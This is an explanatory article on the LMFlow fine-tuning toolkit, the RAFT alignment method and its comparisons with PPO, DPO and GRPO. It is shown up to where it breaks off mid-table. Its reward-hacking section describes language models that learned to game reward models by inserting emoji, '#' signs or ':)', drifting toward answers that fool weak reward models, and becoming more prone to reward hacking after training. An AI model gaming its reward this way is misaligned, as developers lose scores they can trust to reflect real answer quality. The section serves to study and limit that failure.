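# LMFlow, RAFT and the Robin models: an open toolkit for fine-tuning and aligning language models

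## What LMFlow does and the problem it was built for

LMFlow is an open-source toolkit for fine-tuning large language models, which means training an existing model further to suit a particular field, task or style of answering. Tong Zhang's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) released the first version of LMFlow on 27 March 2023, according to its project page. The group later published RAFT, a method for training a model to give answers that people prefer, and the Robin chat models, which it made with LMFlow.

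The release came soon after LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave researchers access to the weights. In a review of models built on LLaMA, Fu (2023) credits Alpaca with setting off a wave of them in March. Alpaca was a decent chatbot that Stanford researchers had made by training a small LLaMA model to imitate a stronger model's answers.

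A group that wanted to do something similar needed several tools. Hugging Face's Transformers library loaded the model, its PEFT library offered forms of training that needed less computing power, Microsoft's DeepSpeed spread the memory load, and the TRL library ran reinforcement learning. Diao, Pan and colleagues (2023) argued in *LMFlow* that no public toolkit made fine-tuning easy across different models. They built a common set of scripts and data formats on top of existing libraries, including PEFT and DeepSpeed. A revised version of the paper (Diao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) won the best demo award at NAACL, a major conference on language processing.

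### The training methods LMFlow combines

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same arithmetic to hand-picked examples. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the loss

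loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

and so makes the example answer more likely. Instruction tuning is SFT on pairs of instructions and good responses.

Perplexity is computed from the same quantity. It is e raised to the average −log p per token over some reference text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty at each step is, on average, the same as in an even choice among four tokens.

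SFT needs somebody to write the good answer. Often it is easier to say which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of that kind of judgement. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r. The usual recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer the chosen answer is σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one comparison is then

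loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a reward of 3 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

In 2023 the standard way to train a model against such a score was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another model, the critic, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes the answer's tokens more probable if the score is above the estimate and less probable if it is below. It also limits how much changing these probabilities can improve the training objective in one update, because the estimates are noisy and a big step in the wrong direction can ruin the model.

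The score that PPO pursues usually includes a deduction, the KL penalty:

r(x, y) − β · log [ p_trained(y | x) / p_reference(y | x) ]

The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before RLHF. The log term, averaged over the trained model's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from that copy, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. The formula subtracts this penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. Without it, the trained model can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well.

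PPO therefore usually keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, the reference, the critic and the reward model. If each has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights alone take 56 GB. The trained model and the critic also need much more memory for gradients and optimizer states. Most university groups didn't have nearly that much memory available, and this requirement was one of the motives for RAFT.

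### From raw model to aligned model

Diao and colleagues describe four possible stages. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant and starts from LLaMA-7B. In domain adaptation, it continues pretraining the model on unlabelled medical text, such as papers and textbooks, to teach it the field's vocabulary and facts. In task adaptation, it trains the model on examples of one job, such as question answering or summarization. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to follow requests in general, and this stage produced the Robin models. In the last stage, alignment, the hospital collects comparisons of answers, trains a reward model on them and uses it to tune the assistant. LMFlow's own alignment method is RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its best-scored answers. Users can skip stages. The group's medical models, for instance, were made with task adaptation alone.

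At launch two data formats covered most of this. Each file is in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data, and declares a type followed by a list of instances. TextOnly holds raw text and serves domain adaptation:

```json
{
  "type": "text_only",
  "instances": [
    { "text": "Statins lower cholesterol in the blood." }
  ]
}
```

In a support thread, LMFlow's *Causal LM finetuning*, the maintainers explain that the toolkit recognizes this type and trains the model to predict the next word over the whole sequence. Text2Text separates what the model receives from what it should produce:

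```json
{
  "type": "text2text",
  "instances": [
    {
      "input": "[abstract] Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?",
      "output": "yes"
    }
  ]
}
```

OptimalScale's *Dataset* documentation (OptimalScale is the project's name on GitHub) has since added a format for multi-turn conversations. It also describes a format that pairs a "chosen" conversation with a "rejected" one in each instance, as the Bradley-Terry loss requires, but still marks this format as work in progress.

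### Fitting the job into memory

A lack of memory usually stops small groups from fine-tuning large language models. A 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 14 GB. For each parameter, training adds a gradient (14 GB in total) and the two running averages kept by the common Adam optimizer (28 GB). The total of 56 GB is close to the 59 GB that Zhang's group later measured for full training of a 7B model.

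Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the largest part of this memory use. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix it targets. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. At rank 8, the thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original. Only these numbers need gradients and running averages, and after training the user can add the product to the frozen weights.

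LMFlow's other memory savers work on different parts of the problem:

- Gradient checkpointing discards intermediate results on the way through the model and recomputes them when training needs them, trading time for memory.
- DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3 offload divides the weights, gradients and running averages among the available GPUs and moves part of them into ordinary computer memory.
- FlashAttention computes the interactions between tokens block by block, so that the GPU never has to store the full table of them.

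In March 2024 the group added its own method, Layerwise Importance Sampled AdamW (LISA), to the toolkit. In *LISA*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded the average size of the weights in each layer during training. Under LoRA, the average for the embedding layer (which turns tokens into vectors) or the output head (which turns vectors back into token probabilities) was often hundreds of times that of the middle layers. Full training showed no such skew. They took this as a hint about which layers matter most, and tried to copy the pattern without LoRA's low-rank restriction.

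LISA keeps the embedding layer and the output head trainable throughout. It picks a few middle layers at random, typically two or four, trains them for K steps, then freezes them and picks again. This saves memory because frozen layers need no gradients or running averages. Although the name refers to importance sampling, every middle layer has the same chance of selection, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling may not be the best choice.

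Measured memory use for a 7B model was 21 to 24 GB with LISA, compared with 23 to 28 GB with LoRA and 59 GB with full training. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, Llama-2-7B scored 4.94 after LISA, 4.75 after full training and 4.45 after LoRA. LISA did worse than full training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama-2-70B scored 61.1 with LISA and 67.1 with full training.

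These measurements help assess the claim in the original LMFlow paper that five hours on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 are enough to train a personalized 7B model. The card's 24 GB of memory is too little for full training without offloading, but LoRA at rank 128 fits, using 23 GB even with the other memory savers switched off. So using a single 3090 is believable, but the five hours are harder to judge because training time grows with the amount of data and the claim doesn't include a dataset size.

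### The medical models

The first showcase was medicine. The group said in its launch announcement that a tuned model "beats ChatGPT on medical domain", and released medical versions of LLaMA at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 1 April 2023. Diao and colleagues tuned the models on the training questions from two datasets. PubMedQA contains research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe from a paper's abstract with the conclusion removed. MedMCQA contains four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They held back a third dataset, MedQA-USMLE, drawn from the US medical licensing exam, to test whether the training carried over. They trained all the weights of the 7B model. For the 33B model they used LoRA, which took about 16 hours on one server with eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of the time, or about 128 GPU-hours.

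| Accuracy, % | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA-USMLE (not in training) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 5.2 | 24.3 | 27.1 | 18.9 |
| LLaMA-33B, untuned | 1.8 | 30.3 | 43.4 | 25.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, tuned | 75.1 | 49.9 | 44.5 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA-33B, tuned | 74.0 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 58.5 |
| InstructGPT-175B | 73.2 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 |
| ChatGPT | 63.9 | 44.7 | 57.0 | 55.2 |
| Human expert | 78.0 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 |

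The announcement is right that both tuned LLaMA models score slightly higher on average than the ChatGPT of early 2023. Their lead comes entirely from the two datasets whose training questions they were fine-tuned on, so it would have been fairer to limit the claim to those two question formats. On MedQA-USMLE, ChatGPT is ahead of the 7B model by 12.5 points and the 33B model by 5.7.

The gain over the untuned scores looks much larger, but it needs careful interpretation because PubMedQA alone accounts for 62% of the 7B model's total gain and 72% of the 33B model's. An untuned score of 1.8 on that test is strangely low, since guessing among its three answers would score about 33. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, report that answering "yes" every time scores 55.2. The larger LLaMA also does worse than the smaller one here, though it does clearly better on the licensing exam.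 Ignorance of medicine can't explain that pattern. More likely, raw LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning, continued the text in a way that the scoring program could not read as yes, no or maybe.

Learning to answer in the right form could account for somewhere between 70% and 96% of the 69.9 points that the 7B model gained on PubMedQA. The first 50 points only bring it level with a program that prints "yes" every time. The last 20 require some reading of the abstracts, but LLaMA may have been able to do most of that before tuning. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), a survey that ran many models on the same tests, lists 72.4 for untuned LLaMA-7B and 73.6 for LLaMA-13B, apparently with one worked example in the prompt. The tuned 7B model scored 75.1, only 2.7 points above the untuned one, which is hard to tell from sampling noise on a test of at most 1,000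 questions. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different prompts.

Later results fit this reading. In *MedLLM* (2026), Mistral-7B, a stronger general model than LLaMA-7B, scored 17.8 on PubMedQA, again well under chance, while a medical LLaMA fine-tuned on that set reached 72.9. Tuning helps much less when the starting model already answers in a usable form. In *Instruction Tuning and CoT Prompting for Contextual Medical QA with LLMs* (2025), it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 64.6 to 71.4 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 76.4 to 78.6. In *M-QALM* (2024), the standard deviation of several models' accuracies on medical questions shrank from 9.0 to 1.7 after fine-tuning. This would be expected if much of the initial spread came from how well each model handled the format, although a common ceiling on what the models could learn from the data would have a similar effect.

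Some evidence points the other way. *PMC-LLaMA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) followed LMFlow in training on PubMedQA's artificial questions, which a program had made from the titles of papers, and testing on the questions that experts had labelled. Jin and colleagues report that the answer is "yes" for 92.8% of the artificial questions and "maybe" for none. A model that only copied those frequencies would score about 54 on the expert-labelled questions. The tuned LLaMAs score some 20 points higher, so they were certainly using the abstracts, whether or not the tuning taught them to.

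The licensing exam is the better test of the medical skill that tuning added, because none of its questions were in the training data. The 7B model's score on it rose from 27.1, barely above the 25 expected from guessing among four options, to 44.5. The 33B model, which evidently could already handle such questions, gained 7.9 points. Wu and colleagues independently fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the training questions of all three sets, including the licensing exam, and their model also scored 44.5 on it. Their scores of 73.4 on PubMedQA and 48.5 on MedMCQA were within two points of LMFlow's, so the tuned results replicate. But if training on the exam's own questions adds nothing to training on another country's multiple-choice exams, part of the gain probably comes from learning to pick one of four options.

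Even the tuned models' scores depend on the prompt and sampling settings. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) tested medical models on clinical cases from two leading journals. Three of the small models, all descendants of LLaMA or Llama 2, gave only incomprehensible answers to the first prompt. One of them, a 7B PMC-LLaMA, gave valid answers only after the testers used its developer's recommended sampling settings.

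## How RAFT works and how it compared with PPO in 2023

RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) has the same aim as PPO but uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had the model write many answers itself, rather than relying on people for examples, and used the reward model to select which answers to fine-tune it on.

### The algorithm

Each round has three steps:

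1. Take a batch of b prompts and let the current model write K answers to each.
2. Score every answer with the reward model and keep the top answer to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the b answers that remain.

The next round starts from the fine-tuned model, and training continues until the reward levels off. In the main experiment b was 2,048. With K = 32, each round generates 65,536 answers and keeps 2,048, about 3%. Writing an answer takes much less computation than training on one, which limits the computation wasted on discarded answers. The user also sets a temperature, which controls how varied the answers are.

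K matters because the model learns only from its own answers. Suppose one in five of its answers to a prompt is good, and the reward model always scores good answers above bad ones. Eight answers are all bad with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so best-of-8 finds a good one about 83% of the time. Fine-tuning on the selected answers raises the model's share of good answers from 20% part of the way towards 83%, and the next round builds on that. If only one answer in a hundred is good, best-of-8 finds one about 8% of the time and best-of-32 about 28%. If the model never writes a good answer, increasing K doesn't help, and RAFT still trains it on the highest-scoring bad one.

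RAFT's selection depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or adding 5 to all the scores for one prompt, leaves the same answer on top and produces the same training data. PPO uses the size of the score, so its implementations usually rescale and clip rewards to keep training stable. Dong and colleagues tested this difference by adding random noise to the rewards. PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT with K = 32 changed much less. Ranking discards some information, since it treats a top answer the same whether it scored slightly or far above the others.

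An earlier version of the paper also ranked answers across the whole batch, which takes less computation because one answer per prompt is enough. But when a reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, its scores are of little use for comparing answers to different prompts, so the final version ranks each prompt's answers separately.

RAFT saves memory because its steps can run separately. The language model can generate and store all its answers before the reward model scores them, and training can start after that. The GPUs need to hold only one model at a time, while PPO usually needs four, so a group with enough memory for SFT on a model can also run RAFT on it. The group had trained a 13B reward model that picked the preferred answer in 81.7% of held-out pairs, but PPO ran out of memory with it. Both methods therefore used a 3B reward model, which was right about 76%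 of the time.

RAFT can also include the KL penalty, which the user subtracts from each answer's reward before ranking. Suppose answer A has a reward of 3.0 and a penalty log term of 12, while answer B has a reward of 2.6 and a log term of 2. Without the penalty, A ranks higher. With β = 0.1, A drops to 1.8 and B to 2.4, so the model trains on B, which is closer to what it would have written at the start. The penalty also makes the reward's scale matter again. If the reward model's scores were three times as large, A would rank higher at the same β, by 7.8 to 7.6.

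### The gain from a larger K

Dong and colleagues give an upper bound on the benefit of selection, which grows only as the square root of log K. The argument behind bounds of this kind is short. Let the rewards of a model's answers to one prompt have mean μ and spread σ, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For any t > 0, the exponential of the best answer's reward is at most the sum of the exponentials of all K rewards, so

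exp(t · (E[max r] − μ)) ≤ K · exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logs and dividing by t gives E[max r] − μ ≤ (log K)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log K).

| K | Upper bound on the gain from one selection | Average gain if rewards are normally distributed | Measured reward after RAFT (temperature 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.04σ | 1.42σ | 2.180 |
| 16 | 2.35σ | 1.77σ | 2.251 |
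| 32 | 2.63σ | 2.07σ | 2.329 |

Going from K = 8 to K = 32 quadruples the number of generated answers and raises the bound by 29%. The measured improvement over the SFT model's reward of 0.772 grew by only 11%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the bound covers a single selection from a fixed model, while RAFT repeats the selection. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected answers perfectly, two rounds with K = 32 would be equivalent to picking the best of 32² = 1,024 answers from the original model. A run with a small K can therefore partly catch up with more rounds. Three data points are too few to confirm the square-root form, but they suggest that a group with limited computing power loses little by choosing K = 8.

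### The main experiment

The main test used LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, a set of 112,000 training comparisons in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies. They then trained the 3B reward model on the comparisons and ran RAFT and PPO, both starting from the fine-tuned model, on a server with eight Nvidia A40 GPUs. To save memory, they dropped prompts longer than 256 tokens, which left about 82,000.

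| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity | Word variety (MSTTR-100) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −0.435 | 4.781 | 0.579 | 119.9 |
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 0.597 | 145.4 |
| After SFT and PPO | 2.077 | 4.156 | 0.597 | 127.8 |
| After SFT and RAFT (K = 32) | 2.294 | 4.031 | 0.611 | 156.2 |

MSTTR-100 is the average share of distinct words in stretches of 100 words, so higher means more varied.

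Both methods raised the reward a great deal but worsened perplexity somewhat. RAFT's final reward was 0.217 higher than PPO's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer an answer that scores higher by that much about 55% of the time. RAFT's lead of 1.522 over the SFT model corresponds to 82%. So on the reward model's scale, the choice between RAFT and PPO mattered much less than using either one. RAFT was also faster, taking 5 to 7 hours compared with 8.7 for PPO.

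Both methods were trained to maximise rewards from the same model that produced these scores, so human judgements are a more independent check. Seven people compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written which. Against one PPO setting, RAFT won 66 comparisons, lost 14 and tied 20. Against another, it won 44, lost 32 and tied 24. The first result is very unlikely to arise by chance, but the second is weak evidence, since 76 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

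### How well the comparison holds up

PPO's results depended a good deal on its settings. A second PPO setting reached a reward of about 2.16, about the same as RAFT's 2.143 with K = 8 and a temperature of 1.0. The group tried several values of K and temperature for RAFT and several KL coefficients for PPO, so the fairest comparison is probably between the best run of each, where RAFT's reward was about 0.17 higher.

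PPO also used LoRA, because full training did not fit in memory, while RAFT trained all the weights. Results in the earlier version of the paper suggest that this was not a serious handicap for PPO, because LoRA barely changed RAFT's reward. With an older reward model that had an accuracy of 68%, the reward was 3.444 for RAFT with LoRA, 3.458 for the best fully trained RAFT model and 3.448 for PPO with LoRA, each with an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* also reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at low rank.

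The learning rate is a more plausible source of unfairness. Thinking Machines recommends a learning rate about ten times larger for LoRA than for full training. PPO with LoRA ran at 0.00001, half the rate that RAFT used for full training, and the only alternative the group tried was lower. PPO often needs smaller steps than SFT, so this doesn't prove that the rate was too low, but a search over two values could easily have missed a better PPO baseline.

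The earlier control also implies that RAFT and PPO were tied in that experiment. RAFT led only in the later experiment, which had a better reward model and a new round of tuning. The 2023 results support the claim that RAFT can match PPO with less memory and time, but give much weaker support to the claim that it produces better models.

Answer length complicates even the human judgements. RAFT's answers were 22% longer than PPO's, and Dong and colleagues had noticed in the earlier experiment that reward rose with length during RAFT training. Part of RAFT's lead could come from its longer answers, which may have impressed the human judges too. The setup may have contributed to the difference in length, since in the earlier version PPO cut off each answer at a random limit between 64 and 128 tokens, while RAFT always had the full 128.

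A longer answer can also contain more mistakes. In one sample conversation that Diao and colleagues reproduce, a user asks about a strong hurricane that hit the Florida Keys in 1935. The PPO model's answer correctly states that the 1935 storm was stronger than Katrina. The RAFT model's answer is fuller but describes the wrong storm, the hurricane of 1938, and gives a death toll of over 6,000, roughly ten times the real figure. A single example can't show which model was more accurate overall, and none of the measures in the table above would detect such an error.

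The evidence favours RAFT more clearly on stability. In the earlier experiments, every RAFT run with the chosen settings converged, but some PPO runs collapsed into repeated strings or stopped answering the prompt. The reported PPO scores are averages over three successful runs, so they don't reflect these failures. The failures would matter to a small group with one server, because each one uses up hours of computing time.

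The group also describes the test inconsistently. Diao and colleagues report the same rewards as the final RAFT paper but attribute them to 2,000 test samples averaged over eight random seeds, whereas the RAFT paper gives 4,608 samples. The table caption in the earlier RAFT version uses the same wording, so they probably carried it over by mistake.

### Other models and tasks

RAFT separates writing answers from training on them, so the answers can come from a different model. Dong and colleagues used this for distillation, training a small model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, on answers from a stronger one. This avoids the limit in the worked example above, since the small model can learn from good answers that it would almost never have written itself.

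An earlier test on everyday conversation shows that RAFT is unnecessary when the dataset already contains the replies that score highest. The reward measured how closely a reply matched the dataset's own in wording and intent, and plain SFT on the dataset's replies beat both RAFT and PPO. RAFT's best model still scored higher than PPO's after training on only 2,560 selected samples, while PPO used all 35,000 prompts.

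The group also applied RAFT to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had become poor at small 256 × 256 pictures. The model drew ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and a program that predicts how attractive people find an image selected the best pictures for training. Picture quality improved for those ten prompts and for objects not named in them. RAFT took 8.4 minutes, compared with 415 for DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for image generators. RAFT was therefore about 49 times faster, a far larger saving than on language models, but the size of such a gap depends heavily on how well each method is implemented and when training stops.

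### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT helps limit it because developers can inspect the selected answers before the model trains on them.

The group's own experience supports this for crude reward hacks. In an early run, the reward model gave higher scores to answers containing emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began adding both at random. The group noticed the problem when the variety of the selected text fell sharply, and cleaned or deleted the affected answers before training on them. A model trained with PPO learned a similar trick, repeating ":)". In that case the group restarted training, because PPO generates answers and learns from them in one loop, which makes it hard to insert a cleaning step.

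Inspecting samples is much less likely to catch a reward model that is slightly wrong about ordinary-looking answers. The group studied this by training two weaker reward models, based on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo-1.3B, and using the 3B reward model as a stand-in for true preferences. Under both RAFT and PPO, the 3B model's score rose at first and then fell, while the weak model's score kept climbing or levelled off. With the GPT-2 reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO on both scores but then lost a large part of its gain on the 3B score. The decline was much smaller with GPT-Neo-1.3B, which agreed better with the 3B model. The reward model's quality evidently mattered more here than being able to inspect the samples.

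Later experiments with coding models give a further reason for doubt. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal reports that training on perfectly labelled outcomes can still make a model more prone to reward hacking. Only half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned a test case, and seven in a random sample of ten looked innocent. Unlike RAFT, the experiment took answers written under one prompt and trained the model to give them under another, but it shows that training data can look harmless to a reader and still make a model behave worse.

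Selecting outputs by reward carries this risk even without fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relation between the reward model's score and the true reward for best-of-K and reinforcement learning. In its reinforcement learning tests, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score for a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the true reward, so RAFT's optional penalty may not reduce the risk much. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the problem was worse when the reward model was trained on fewer comparisons or noisy ones.

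In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimated how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70B reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller reward models on those labels, and measured the true gain from optimizing against the smaller models. The gain grew roughly as √min(log M, D), where M is the number of comparisons and D is the allowed drift from the starting model, measured as KL divergence. Drift beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks reward hacking.

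This limit is fairly strict for RAFT. Choosing the best of 32 answers causes a drift of at most 2.5, and two perfect rounds cause about 5.9. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log M by only 2.3, slightly less than the drift from one such selection. Real fine-tuning moves the model less per round, but RAFT as described continues until the reward stops rising, and by then the model may well have drifted too far. Dong and colleagues found that the true reward typically fell once the reward model's score had flattened or slowed, and they recommend stopping early. Choosing the stopping point well requires a judge other than the reward model used in training, such as a stronger reward model or regular human comparisons.

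## What later work found about RAFT

RAFT's central loop, in which a model trains on the best of its own outputs, predates RAFT. Expert iteration (2017) used it for board games. A tree search found better moves than a neural network could pick alone, the network learned to copy them, and the improved network guided the next search. STaR (2022) applied the idea to language models by fine-tuning a model on its own explanations that led to a correct answer. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* that STaR samples only one answer per problem and restarts from the original model each round, whereas RAFT samples several and continues from the latest model. STaR also gives the model the solution to problems it has failed and prompts it for an explanation. When Yao and colleagues tried this,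 models often wrote faulty reasoning but still stated the correct answer.

RRHF, published in the same month as RAFT, also ranks several answers by reward. It adds a loss term that penalizes the model for giving a worse answer a higher probability than a better one, so it makes some use of the worse answers. Llama 2, released by Meta three months later, combined rejection sampling with PPO. RAFT's contribution was therefore fairly modest. It replaced STaR's check for correct answers with a learned preference score, which let the loop work on open-ended chat and images, and it showed that the result could replace PPO.

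Developers now often use rejection-sampling fine-tuning as one training stage, usually alongside reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning with rejection sampling in between, a pattern it credits to DeepSeek's 2025 work. The model from the first stage writes four answers per question, filtering leaves about a million examples, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model is trained on them. *MintAct* (2026) describes training separate specialists for mobile, desktop, web and visual tasks, then fine-tuning a single model on about 90,000 of their successful runs. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful answers from early reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data. In all three cases, a model is fine-tuned on good answers obtained through reinforcement learning, which is closer to distillation than to using RAFT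 as a replacement for PPO.

### RLHF Workflow and iterative DPO

RAFT discards every answer except the best. In the group's next recipe, *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also used the worst answer. They trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

DPO starts from the reward with a KL penalty. The model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to p_reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging gives

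r(x, y) = β · log [ p(y | x) / p_reference(y | x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, which leaves a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −log σ( β · log [ p(y⁺ | x) / p_reference(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log [ p(y⁻ | x) / p_reference(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. The loss falls as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻.

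The recipe runs for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. In each round, the current model writes 8 or 16 answers to each prompt (the paper gives both figures), a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. On AlpacaEval 2, where a strong model compares answers with a reference model's, the length-adjusted win rate was 10.2% after SFT, 22.5% after DPO on a fixed dataset and 31.3% after iterative DPO. Meta's chat version of the same model scored 22.9%.

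These results show that fresh answers help, since the fixed-dataset model also learned from pairs. The comparison has no model trained only on the best answers, so it doesn't show whether also training on the worst ones helps. In a later mathematics test by the same group, iterative DPO scored lower than RAFT.

### GRPO and the answers RAFT leaves out

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so training can use this verifiable reward instead of a reward model. The usual method for such tasks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO drops PPO's critic and compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

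weight = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers to a prompt is correct and rewards are 1 or 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO gives the correct answer a weight of +1.73 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.58. This makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. RAFT trains only on the correct answer. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every GRPO weight is zero and the prompt has no effect.

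GRPO's weights also balance easy and hard prompts. With eight answers per prompt, the positive weights add up to 2.65 whether one answer is correct or seven are. Many later versions of RAFT train on every correct answer, so a prompt with seven correct answers counts seven times as much as a prompt with one. The original RAFT avoids this by using only one answer per prompt.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains why ignoring failures matters less at first. With rewards of 1 and 0, the basic reinforcement learning update also ignores failed answers, so RAFT on fresh samples initially moves the model in the same direction. The difference comes from repeated training on small samples. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and a pointless phrase appears in two of the correct ones and two of the wrong ones. In GRPO, the updates for that phrase cancel out,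 but RAFT trains the model on both correct answers that contain it. Over a huge sample this would do no harm, because the phrase would be no more common among correct answers than among all answers. In small samples it will sometimes be more common among correct answers by chance. RAFT then reinforces the phrase and draws the next round's samples from the altered model.

### The 2025 retest by RAFT's authors

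*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on mathematics. Its authors include Zhang, Dong and Xiong from the original RAFT paper. They drew prompts from a set of about 860,000 problems, 1,024 at a time, and had the current model write four answers to each. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per test problem.

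| Average accuracy, % | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT roughly matched PPO, as it had in 2023. It trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ closed nearly all of that gap.

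Plain RAFT makes several updates on each batch of answers, so after the first update it is training on answers from a slightly outdated model. RAFT++ corrects for this with importance sampling. For each token in a correct answer, it computes the ratio s of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. RAFT++ then maximizes min(s, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)), where clip keeps s within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, once a token's probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, raising it further on the same batch does not increase the objective. With importance sampling but no clipping, the model did worse than with plain RAFT.

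RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues trace the slowdown to a collapse in entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is 1.39 for an even choice among four tokens and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. Raising the probability of one correct answer lowers the probability of all others, including correct ones the model didn't happen to write. This is efficient early on, when any working solution is an improvement. Later the model writes nearly the same answer every time and rarely discovers a better one. GRPO's negative weights counteract this by moving probability from failed answers to the alternatives.

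Raising the upper clipping limit is an alternative to using negative weights. When Xiong and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.28 on the Llama model, RAFT++'s entropy stayed steadier and its rewards were higher late in training.

They also tested which part of GRPO matters most, starting from Reinforce, a simpler method that here gave correct answers a weight of +1 and wrong ones −1. Dropping prompts with only wrong answers brought the largest gain. On such prompts, Reinforce makes every sampled answer less likely without a correct example to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little. Reinforce-Rej, which changes Reinforce only by dropping the all-wrong and all-correct prompts, performed as well as GRPO. RAFT also skips all-wrong prompts if it accepts only correct answers, which helps explain why RAFT and GRPO performed so similarly.

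### Collapse in a small model

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, found much worse results for a very small model. They trained three models with LoRA on 1,800 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with eight answers per problem, and tested them on five English benchmarks.

| Average accuracy, % | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
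|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
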